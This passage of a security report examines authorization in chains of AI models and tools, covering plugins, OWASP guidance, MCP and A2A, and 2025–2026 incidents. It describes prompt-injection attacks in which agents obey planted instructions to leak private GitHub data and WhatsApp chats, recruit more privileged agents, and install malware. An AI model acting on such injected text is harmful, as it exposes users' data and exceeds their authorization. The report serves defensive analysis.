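Plugins outside ChatGPT had the same problem. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes three flaws in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. Each was in a ready-made component that sent a user's question to a model and used the model's answer to call something else. The calculator component ran whatever program code the model produced, without checking that it was arithmetic. Another component did not check that the model was contacting the intended web service, and a third passed database commands from the model straight to the database. Anyone who could influence the model's output could run code through the calculator, reach other internet addresses or issue their own database commands. Several people found the calculator flaw independently, and one reported it publicly in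 January 2023, before ChatGPT had plugins. The flaws affected only applications that used these components, which NVIDIA thought had been included largely as examples. LangChain later removed all three from its core library.

The flaws that Salt Security (2024) announced in March 2024 were in how users linked plugins to their accounts, and they did not require prompt injection. According to a news article republished by Vulners, a database of software vulnerabilities, ChatGPT did not check that a user had started the installation of a plugin, so an attacker could get their own plugin installed on someone else's account and receive that person's messages. PluginLab, a toolkit that many developers used, did not properly authenticate users, which could have given an attacker access to another person's GitHub account through a plugin called AskTheCode. Several other plugins did not check the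 web address to which they sent login credentials. Salt Security sells protection for this kind of service, but the companies involved fixed all the flaws, and it reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them. A confirmation before each action would not have defended well against the PluginLab flaw, because the plugin would have asked the attacker instead of the account's owner.

### OWASP's entry on insecure plugin design

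OWASP's 2023 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models included an entry on plugins, *LLM07*, "Insecure Plugin Design". The entry is for people who build plugins and covers input checking and access control. Three of its points on access control apply directly to chains.

OWASP warns that a plugin may "blindly trust other plugins" and assume that its input came from the user. In the invoice chain, the payment service makes this mistake if it treats the account number as the employee's choice. Systems may also fail to track authorization across plugins. The employee may have authorized the assistant to look up invoices, but the later payment request doesn't show what the employee authorized and what the supplier's text added. OWASP also warns against authentication "without explicit authorization to a particular plugin". A service may correctly identify a user but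 never check whether that user has allowed this plugin to act for them.

OWASP recommends seven preventions. They vary a good deal in how easily someone could test them.

| Prevention | Requirement or advice? | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, typed inputs with range checks wherever possible | Mostly a requirement | Whether the plugin refuses a value of the wrong type or size. For free text, OWASP asks only for careful inspection. |
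| Input validation according to OWASP's general standard for application security | A requirement once someone selects the rules that apply | Whether the plugin meets each selected rule |
| Thorough inspection and testing, including automated scans | Partly a requirement | Whether the scans took place. OWASP does not define "adequate" validation. |
| Least privilege and as little functionality as possible | Advice | Nothing, until someone lists the privileges that the plugin needs |
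| Appropriate identities, such as OAuth, and keys that reflect the plugin route | Partly a requirement | Whether the plugin refuses a request without a valid credential. What counts as "appropriate" is open. |
| Manual confirmation of any action by a sensitive plugin | A requirement once someone decides which plugins are sensitive | Whether the plugin acts without confirmation |
| OWASP's recommendations on the ten main risks for web interfaces | Advice | Little, because the entry does not select any particular recommendation |

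Except for confirmation, the preventions that are easiest to test do the least to solve the three problems with access control. A typed input, like OpenAI's strict mode, would accept the supplier's doctored account number. Confirmation, which is roughly what Zapier added, would also work for the invoice if the employee checked the account number before approving and knew what it should be.

OWASP names the failure to track authorization as a cause of harm, but none of its seven preventions explains how to track it. The closest recommends that authorization decisions "reflect the plugin route rather than the default interactive user". A payment service that followed this recommendation could identify requests that came through an assistant and set a lower limit for them than for an employee at a keyboard, but the requests still would not show that the account number came from an invoice.

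NVIDIA's advice is stricter. The company recommends giving each call only the lowest level of privilege held by anyone who contributed text to the conversation, which is close to Willison and Bista's rule. It also recommends that applications generally not use a plugin that needs authorization after calling any other plugin, because authorization across plugins is complex. This second rule is easy to test, since the order of calls is simple to record. However, it would make the office assistant useless for paying invoices, because the assistant has to look up the invoice first.

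### What replaced the plugins and the entry

From 19 March 2024, ChatGPT users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them. OpenAI had already introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that connect to outside services through "actions". Iqbal and colleagues note that actions have much the same structure as plugins. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* lists "None" as the default authentication setting, and OpenAI suggests that developers consider keeping this default for a user's first interactions, because some people give up if they have to log in. OpenAI does, however, require actions that use OAuth to include a "state" value, which a service can use to check that the person finishing a login is the one who started it. ChatGPT had lacked such a check when users installed plugins.

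OpenAI has since revived the name "plugin" for add-ons that can include tools connected through MCP. Its *Plugin guidelines* now forbid descriptions that steer the model towards one plugin over others, which would rule out Expedia's 2023 wording. They also forbid tools from instructing the model to call another plugin. Reviewers can check both rules by reading what a developer submits, but the rules don't cover web pages that a plugin later fetches, and such a page caused the problem in Rehberger's case. OpenAI relies on the developer of the receiving plugin to handle that risk. OpenAI's *Security privacy* advises developers to assume that prompt injection "will reach your server" and to check every input.

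OWASP dropped plugin design as a separate entry in its 2025 list. The closest replacement is the entry on excessive agency, which was already on the 2023 list and concerns systems whose tools have more functions, permissions or independence than they need. That entry covers least privilege and user approval, and it recommends that the systems behind the tools check authorization themselves rather than leave the decision to the model. The main access-control advice therefore survived, and OWASP later added separate lists for agents and for MCP. But excessive agency is mainly a problem for the company that assembles an application and decides what its model may do. The 2023 entry on plugin design had addressed the plugin's developer, who has to decide whether to trust incoming requests.

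## Connection protocols: the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI could set rules for the plugins in its own store because it decided which ones to list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no comparable gatekeeper. A developer writes a server once, and any application that supports the protocol can connect to it. The checks a server must make before acting on a request therefore depend on the protocol's specification and on whoever runs the server. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, a fourfold increase that year.

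### Host, client and server

MCP has three parts, described in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or a programming tool. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to a server. The server is a separate program that offers tools, and sometimes data and ready-made prompts. In the invoice chain, the office assistant would run in a host and reach the lookup model and the payment service through separate servers.

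A server can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through a channel called stdio. A remote server runs on another machine and receives requests over the web. MCP's authorization rules cover only the web connections.

One design principle in the Model Context Protocol's architecture description is that "servers should be extremely easy to build". The host is supposed to handle the complicated parts. This probably helped the protocol spread, but in a chain the server receives the request, and every check the designers ask of it makes it harder to build.

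### Five versions in twenty months

The November 2024 launch version of the Model Context Protocol left authentication and authorization out of the core specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Clients and servers could agree on their own methods. Zhou and colleagues attribute the omission to the protocol's origins as a way to connect programs on one machine.

In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol added what its list of changes describes as a comprehensive authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth. Model Context Protocol (2025) required clients to send their token with every request and servers to check that it was valid, but it did not require a server to check that the token was meant for that server. This omission matters less in the main example, where the server issues its own tokens and can easily recognise them, than when several servers accept tokens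 from the same source.

The June 2025 version separated the two jobs by making the MCP server a "resource server", which accepts tokens, while an authorization server logs users in and issues the tokens (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). Parecki (2025), a co-author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, wrote that MCP servers were no longer responsible for issuing tokens or handling logins. Clients also had to state which server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens that worked elsewhere.

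Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the November 2025 changes to permissions and client identity. A server could now ask for an additional scope when an operation needed it, so users no longer had to grant everything at the start. Many clients had been using dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with an authorization server that has no record of it. The designers now recommended that a client use a web address as its name and publish a description of itself there, since the address at least shows who controls the domain.

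The version of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration, so the feature remains available but new software should not adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate and, if a login response names the server that sent it, check the name. The same version removed sessions, which has drawn more criticism than the other changes.

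All these rules are conditional. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page for July 2026 still has the sentence from March 2025 that makes authorization OPTIONAL, and it says that implementers who do support authorization over the web SHOULD follow the rules. Every MUST about tokens is subject to those two conditions, so a remote server that accepts any request from anyone does not violate the token rules. It may violate the requirement for "proper access controls" elsewhere in the specification, but that requirement has no test. Some accounts leave out the conditions. Sohail, in a paper from September 2026, writes that the June 2025 version mandated OAuth 2.1 for hosted servers, and SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports the same of the 2026 version.

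### How a client gets a token

Suppose that the payment service's server does support authorization and follows the rules of July 2026. The office assistant's client then goes through these steps:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document that names its authorization server. The refusal stops anonymous callers. The document also saves the client from having to know in advance where each server's users log in.
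2. The client looks up the authorization server's details and records its identity. It then opens the employee's browser at that server, with a request that names the payment server and the permissions it wants. The employee logs in and approves or refuses. The authorization server must also check that the return address exactly matches one the client has registered, which stops an attacker from having the result sent to a site of their own.
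3. After approval, the authorization server sends a short code back through the browser, usually with its own name. The client compares this name with the identity it recorded. This stops a mix-up attack, in which a dishonest authorization server gets the client to hand over a code that an honest one issued.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created before the login and had sent only in scrambled form. (The name for this technique is PKCE.) Someone who intercepts the code cannot exchange it without the secret.
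5. The authorization server issues a token that names the payment server as its audience, the service it is meant for. If the lookup model's server gets hold of a token meant for itself, it cannot use that token to make payments.
6. The client sends the token with every request, and the payment server must check that the token is valid and that it is the audience. This stops a caller from using a token stolen from, or issued for, some other service. If the token is valid but lacks a permission, the server should refuse and state which scope is missing.

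Some of these protections depend on software that neither the client nor the MCP server controls. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that naming a token's audience works only if the authorization server supports it. The client has to send the payment server's name either way, and the payment server has to check by some means that the token was issued for it.

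The mix-up check has a similar gap. An authorization server SHOULD include its name in the response, but if the server has never advertised that it does so, a client may continue without the name. PKCE does not help here, because the client sends the PKCE secret to the dishonest server along with the code. The designers expect to require the name in a later version.

The consent step also has a weakness when the client runs on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the client's published description shows who controls a web domain, but not which program on the computer is waiting for the code. A malicious program could present the description of a well-known client, and the user would see that client's name on the consent screen. Authorization servers should show an extra warning in such cases, but they don't have to.

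### Token passthrough and shared consent

Suppose instead that the payment service has no MCP server of its own, and a small software company runs one on its behalf. The office assistant already has a token for the payment service. The easiest option for the software company would be to accept this token and forward it with each request. This is called token passthrough, where a server accepts a token that was not issued for it and passes it on to the next service.

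The practice can cause problems even when the payment service receives a valid token from a customer who approved payments. The MCP server may be unable to read the token, and then it cannot tell its clients apart. The payment service's records may show the request as coming from someone other than the server that sent it, which makes an investigation harder. Limits that depend on knowing the real sender stop working. The server also forwards a stolen token if a thief presents one.

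Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) records that the MCP designers had already forbidden token passthrough in June 2025. A server must not accept tokens that were not issued for it, and if it calls another service, it must get a separate token from that service's own authorization server. A tester can check this by sending a server a token with the wrong audience. MCP servers that follow the rule also avoid passing on one broad token, the practice Dantuluri and Sundi criticised.

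The separate token identifies the software company's server to the payment service, and perhaps the account involved, but MCP does not require it to show which client made the original request or what the employee had asked for. Each hop has a proper check, but no check covers the whole chain. This arrangement is common. Of 119 servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, 81 accepted tokens from clients and also acted as clients of some other service.

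A server in the middle can also become a confused deputy during login. Some of these servers use one fixed identity with the outside service for all their clients. If the outside service remembers that a user has approved this identity, it may skip the consent screen when a different client asks for access. An attacker's client can then get into the user's account without the user's approval. Like Tymshare's operating system, the outside service checks the deputy's authority but not that of the party it is acting for. The MCP rules require the server to get the user's consent for each client separately before sending the user on to the outside service.

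### What a valid token leaves unsettled

Authorization was still optional in the Model Context Protocol's working draft on 31 October 2026, so it may stay optional in the next version.

Implementations that use stdio, which connects to local servers, SHOULD NOT follow the authorization flow and instead take their credentials from settings on the machine. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a program on the employee's laptop already runs with the employee's permissions and a browser login would not remove any of them. But those permissions can be considerable, and the security guidance warns that a malicious local server can run any command with the client's privileges. An application that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command and ask for approval, but running the server in a restricted environment is only a SHOULD. If the lookup model's server ran on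 the laptop, it would search the invoice archive with whatever credential somebody had stored there, for every request it received.

Even on a remote server, the token may permit too much. A server that refuses a request SHOULD name the scopes that the operation needs. If it doesn't, the client is supposed to ask for every scope on the server's published list. The designers reason that a general-purpose client cannot know which scopes matter, so the authorization server and the user should decide. They want servers to keep the published list short, but this fallback is still close to the all-or-nothing choice that IFTTT's users faced.

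Even a well-chosen scope would not catch the doctored account number. The protocol's designers list relying on a token's scopes without authorization logic on the server as a common mistake. That is sensible advice, but the protocol leaves the logic to the developer.

Two recent additions offer limited help. An extension for companies, which the Model Context Protocol's blog describes as stable, lets an organisation grant access to servers centrally through its own login system. A company could use it to let only the accounts department's assistants reach the payment server. The July 2026 version also standardises labels that let an operator trace a request from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. After a wrong payment, such a trace could show that the lookup came first, but the payment server does not have to consult it before paying.

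### The argument over removing sessions

Before July 2026, a remote MCP server could give each client a session identifier, which the client sent with its later requests. The July 2026 version of the protocol removes these sessions, and each request now contains all the protocol information the server needs. A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model a handle, an identifier that the model sends back as an ordinary value in a later call.

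The maintainers gave their reasons in a May 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A popular service runs many copies of its server, and sessions tied each client to one copy or forced all the copies to share a store of session data. Now any copy can answer any request, which makes large deployments simpler and cheaper. The maintainers also think handles are often better than hidden session data, because they are visible to the model, which can pass them from one tool to another. The new version also makes an earlier recommendation mandatory. A server may ask the user for something only while it is working on a client's request, so "a user is never prompted out of nowhere".

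Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objects that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Kale, who builds systems that connect agents to company tools, is most concerned about handles. A handle is just text in the conversation, so injected text could reveal one to an attacker or plant a false one. The security company Akamai made a similar criticism before the release. According to SC Media's brief, Akamai thought the new version removed some old risks but made developers responsible for more, including how they treat any data that a client holds and sends back.

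The criticism is partly right. The MCP guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, so a handle can act as the "stolen credential" in Kale's title only if the server breaks this rule. The practical remedy is to tie each handle to the user whose token came with the request, but the guidance makes this only a SHOULD. It also wouldn't stop an attack in which a supplier's email got the office assistant to use one of the employee's own handles for the wrong purpose, because the user would match.

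Kale also describes the session as the former "unit of control", which overstates its role in the old versions. The March 2025 rules already required a token with every request, even within a session, so a server that followed them loses no check on its callers. Developers who relied on the session identifier to keep users' data apart have the most to do, because they now have to write that protection themselves.

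Akamai was also concerned that a request now names the tool twice, once in a header for the equipment that routes traffic and once in the body. A security filter that read only the header could let through a call to a different tool named in the body. The maintainers respond that servers reject requests in which the two names differ, which works if the developer has implemented that check.

### How many public servers ask for credentials

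The newest figures come from *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). Wang, Zhu and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 of about 31,000 eligible remote servers in the official MCP registry and contacted each one without credentials on 24 October and 24 November 2026. In November, 275 servers (27.5%) refused with an error code for missing or insufficient authorization, 549 answered an opening request, 119 were unreachable, and 57 gave some other response. In October, 292 had refused and 626 had answered.

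Wang and colleagues were checking which versions of the protocol the servers supported, and never tried to call a tool. A server may accept a connection without credentials but still require a token before it runs a tool, so the 549 were not necessarily open. The 27.5% is better read as a rough minimum for the share of listed servers that require credentials.

Their data on versions may be more worrying. In November, 523 servers still accepted the older kind of opening request and reported a version in reply. Of these, 17 reported the launch version, which had no authorization rules, and 103 reported the March 2025 version, which lacked the audience check. Together they make up 23% of the 523. Some of these servers may have better protection than their version requires, but improvements to the specification do not reach a server until somebody updates it.

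In a May 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues measured authentication directly and on a larger scale, covering 7,973 live servers found with two search engines for internet-connected machines. They report that 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. They also examined a random sample of the open servers, most of which were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. But one was a company's internal customer database, which gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

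The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, they found a flaw connected with dynamic client registration, which may help explain why the protocol's designers have since deprecated that feature. But the 119 were not typical of the 2,428. The researchers could test only servers that allowed dynamic registration, and strict company access controls kept them out of another 316, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to be tested.

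*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with 380 of 414 servers audited in July 2026 (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Some of the 380 used fixed tokens or keys, so the share of open servers is lower than 92%. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which removes many protected servers from the count. On 21 July, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so any such percentage soon goes out of date.

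The lowest share of open servers comes from the smallest and oldest sample. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports measurements from June 2025, in which 63 of 76 reachable servers required authentication. The hosting platform seems to explain most of this. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, puts a login in front of them, and 53 of its 56 reachable servers required one, compared with 10 of the other 20. Sohail cautions that more careful developers may prefer Smithery. Even so, the pattern fits Felt and colleagues' argument for putting the check in the platform.

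Sohail also points out that a login keeps out researchers and security scanners as well as attackers, so outsiders cannot inspect a protected server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Only seven servers in the sample were open to such a scan. All seven passed, but the number is too small to support any conclusion.

### Agent2Agent

MCP connects a model to tools. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents hand tasks to other agents, including ones that another company built and runs. Two months later, Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open software projects. A2A would suit the second hop of the invoice chain, where the office assistant asks the lookup model for an account number.

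Under version 0.3 of the A2A specification, from July 2025, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that contains its name, web address and skills. The card can also list how callers may authenticate, such as with an API key, OAuth or a digital certificate. The calling agent reads the card, obtains a suitable credential outside the protocol, and sends it with every request. The receiving agent must authenticate each request according to the requirements on its card.

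That last rule is a real security requirement because a tester can check it by reading the card, sending a request without the credential, and seeing whether the agent refuses. But the card's list of authentication methods is optional, so the operator of the lookup agent could omit it and leave nothing to enforce. MCP's strict rules similarly apply only to those who opt in.

The caller also needs to verify the receiving agent's identity. A2A requires encrypted connections in production, and callers should check the receiving agent's certificate, as a browser does with a website. Developers can also sign an Agent Card, but this is optional. A signature can show who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent will do its job well or honestly.

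A2A sends credentials in the HTTP headers of a request, not in the messages that agents exchange. This is a sensible choice for language models because the software that checks credentials does not accept a message's claim to come from the finance director as proof of identity. The model that reads the message may still treat the claim as true.

A2A leaves authorization almost entirely to implementers. After identifying its caller, the receiving agent applies its own policies, which may depend on the skill requested, the data involved or the scopes in an OAuth token. If it needs more credentials during a task, it can pause and tell the caller, which again has to obtain them outside the protocol. A2A does not prescribe a common way to state what the employee allowed the office assistant to do, or to pass that limit on to a third agent.

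With A2A and a well-configured card, the lookup agent could identify the office assistant as the caller and, if the credential specified a user, the employee it was acting for. It could then restrict its search to the invoices that this employee may see, if its developer had written such a rule. But the account number in its answer would still come from the supplier.

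## Failures in deployed chains of tools and models, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers compromised several chains of tools and models in tests, mostly using accounts they had set up. Criminals also attacked chains in live use. They stole data from hundreds of companies through a sales chat assistant, inserted malicious code into a library that connects software to language models, and took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support tool.

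### Two demonstrations with GitHub and WhatsApp

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offers an MCP server that lets an assistant work on a user's projects. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a report by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a test account with one public project and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an assistant. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public project's open issues. The assistant read the planted issue, opened the private projects, and published information from them in the public one, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

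heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's account, so the assistant had the user's own authority and could reach the private projects too. Nothing checked whether a question about one project's issues justified opening another project. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users select "Always Allow" and stop watching.

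Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces such rules, suggested limiting an assistant to one project per session. This would be a proper security requirement because a tester can request a second project and check whether the software blocks the request. It would also inconvenience people who work across several projects.

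GitHub (2025) made a narrower change of its own in August 2025, when it began scanning tool calls on public projects for credentials that an injected instruction might have caused an assistant to paste there. The scan is useful against stolen passwords and keys, but it would probably have missed the salary leaked in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like either.

A month before the GitHub test, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described an assistant connected to two MCP servers. One could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a harmless-looking tool. After the user approved this tool, the researchers' server changed the tool's description to one that caused the assistant to send the user's chat history to a stranger through the user's own WhatsApp account. The assistant never had to call the researchers'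 tool, because the model receives the descriptions of all its tools.

The assistant's software did not ask the user to approve the new description. OpenAI had foreseen this problem in 2023, when it said it would remove plugins that changed after approval, but here the user connected to the servers directly, not through a store. The software did ask the user to confirm the outgoing message, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether a confirmation window appeared. However, the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the start of the text.

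In a second experiment, the researchers made the assistant leak the user's contacts using a single incoming WhatsApp message and no server of their own, although this took more effort. They suspected that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. The weakness has persisted beyond the models of 2025. In June 2026, *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, 2026) reported that SafeBreach Labs had got Google's Gemini to follow instructions hidden in a message notification.

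OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, concerns a WhatsApp MCP server whose local interface required no authentication before version 0.2.1. Another program on the same computer could therefore send messages and files from the user's account without deceiving a model.

### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Salesloft's Drift is a chat assistant for sales teams. Customers can use OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work on threat intelligence at Google, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an intruder used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025.

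SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reported data theft affecting hundreds of Salesforce installations, and Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quoted Larsen as knowing of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other services, so a theft from one service in the chain could give access to the next.

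Salesloft later said that the intruder had been inside its GitHub account from March to June 2025. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that the intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft did not explain why it had stored them there.

Customers had granted Drift their authority to access Salesforce. Salesforce answered requests that carried valid tokens without effectively checking that they came from Drift. A narrower scope would have reduced the loss, but the thief could still have used whatever access it allowed.

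Fernandes and colleagues warned about this kind of break-in in 2018. Drift's language model had no part in it, so the case provides little evidence about how models behave, but it shows what can happen when one company in a chain holds the access credentials for hundreds of others.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. The two companies reconnected their products on 7 September. Larsen and colleagues also found that the intruder had taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection.

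### LiteLLM and the compromised security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call many companies' language models in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index that programmers use to install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code in them that collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a website that did not belong to LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes.

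People who had not chosen LiteLLM could also have been exposed, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically as a component. A developer who had not fixed the version number might have received a malicious version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package with everything the software needs) were safe, because the image specifies exact versions. LiteLLM explains who might have been affected but does not say how many were.

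LiteLLM's chief executive and its technical head gave their explanation in Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*. They believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Three decisions had made this possible:

- LiteLLM ran all the steps of building and publishing its software in one shared environment.
- The credentials for publishing new versions were in that environment, and they stayed valid for a long time.
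- LiteLLM had not fixed the version of Trivy, so a compromised version could arrive without anyone choosing it.

The credential carried LiteLLM's right to publish under its own name. As with Drift, the receiving service accepted a valid credential from the wrong party. Giving a scanner the ability to publish also breached least privilege, because a scanner needs to read code but not to publish it.

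LiteLLM's repairs fit the causes well. It replaced its credentials, paused releases, and separated testing, scanning and publishing. It also began moving to short-lived credentials and signing its container images, which lets users verify where an image came from, but only if they check the signature. It released a clean version on 30 March.

### Meta's support assistant and the Instagram takeovers

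In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to link the accounts to their own email addresses. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* connected the method to the takeover of several well-known accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

The chatbot was part of an account-recovery tool that could send password-reset links. According to Meta's explanation in SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, a bug kept the system from checking that the email address in a request matched the one on the account. The system sent the link to the address in the request, and the attacker could then set a new password and log in. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, kept attackers out of accounts whose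 owners had turned it on.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. The true total may be lower, because Meta may have counted account owners who were resetting their own passwords. The attackers could have read direct messages and, according to This Week in Security, could have got into linked accounts. Meta did not know whether they had taken personal information.

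The support system was a confused deputy because it misused Meta's own authority to reset passwords. Meta told the authorities that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. If that is accurate, the fault lay in ordinary software, which should have compared the requested address with the one on file, however the chatbot interpreted the request. A tester could have found the bug by asking for a reset to an address that was not on file.

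Quarkslab's fix for its medical chatbot would have worked here too. The system could have taken the address from the account's records and ignored any address in the conversation. However, people who have lost their old email address along with their password would need another way to prove who they are.

Meta switched the tool off until it could confirm a fix, cancelled the reset links, reset the passwords and put the affected accounts through a security check. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that takeovers continued for a day after the company first declared the problem solved.

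### ServiceNow's agents recruit each other

In the Meta case, the request came from a person, but ServiceNow's AI agents can also ask each other for help. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests such as IT problems. AppOmni, a security software company, published a demonstration by its researcher Aaron Costello in which an agent recruited another that had more powerful tools than its own.

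Costello tested ServiceNow's agents with its protection against prompt injection on throughout. In one test, Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and had this user file a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent was meant only to read and summarise tickets, so it found a second agent that could change records, and the second agent copied a restricted ticket into the one the low-level user could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records outside the company.

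Both agents worked with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation, but the second had more dangerous tools. Neither the agents nor the software around them checked who had written the text that led to the request. Under Willison and Bista's rule, the first agent would have dropped to the rights of the ticket's author as soon as it read the ticket, and ServiceNow's ordinary access rules would have blocked the copy.

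Three default settings let agents find each other: ServiceNow's standard models supported agent discovery, agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team, and newly published agents were visible to their teammates. According to AppOmni, administrators often did not realise that their agents were in a team.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it was "expected behavior" under the default options. AppOmni advises customers to have a person approve any call that changes records or sends email, and to put agents into small teams that each have the tools for one task. These are sensible measures, but customers will take them only if they know about the problem.

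ServiceNow responded differently to another of Costello's findings, a flaw that let someone without a login impersonate a user and do whatever that user could do (The Hacker News, 2026). ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Software companies generally accept that a stranger must not be able to act as a logged-in user. They have no equally settled rule about which agents may recruit which others, which probably made it easier for ServiceNow to treat the recruiting as a feature.

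### Whether models obey other models more readily than people

The demonstration raises the question of whether a model is less careful when a request comes from another model. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried to get an agent to install malicious software on a test machine, and they delivered the instruction in three ways:

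- When it came directly from a user, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) carried it out.
- When it was hidden in a document that the agent looked up, 15 (83.3%) did.
- When another agent had read the document and passed the instruction on, all 18 did.

Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4) resisted at least one of the first two attacks but followed the other agent's instructions. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

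The 100% figure is the share of models that failed at least once, not how often they obeyed. The researchers used six prompts, with up to three runs each, and called a model vulnerable if it failed once. With the most effective prompt for each route, the success rate was 77.8% through a document and 100% through another agent. This difference is clearer, but it still comes from a single small experiment.

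The reason for the difference is also uncertain. The second agent may have obeyed because its only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, or because it received the command without the manipulative text that had surrounded it in the document. In a follow-up with three of the models, the agents had only a simple tool for testing network connections. The attack then worked when it came from a user or a document but failed through another agent, because the second agent passed on only the part of the request that the tool needed. It worked again with a more flexible tool. The researchers' other conclusion, that models treat having a tool as permission to use it, fits these results better than the idea that models generally trust their peers.

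In July 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published a more careful comparison, *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, which separated several things that change when a request passes through a second model. In their set-up, a planner turns a task into steps and an executor carries them out. They wrote two versions of each of 30 harmful requests, one openly harmful and one that sounded like routine office work. For example, a request to send an attacker money became a request to pay a vendor's invoice.

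The executors were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 planned for the other three, and GPT-4o-mini planned for Claude. Each executor received each request three times under every condition, so each percentage below is based on 90 answers. Another model judged whether the executor had complied.

| How the request reached the executor | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
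|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful, sent directly | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Reworded as routine work, sent directly | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Reworded, through the planner, as an ordinary message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Openly harmful, through the planner, with a note that the planner had approved it | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reworded, through the planner, with the same note | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

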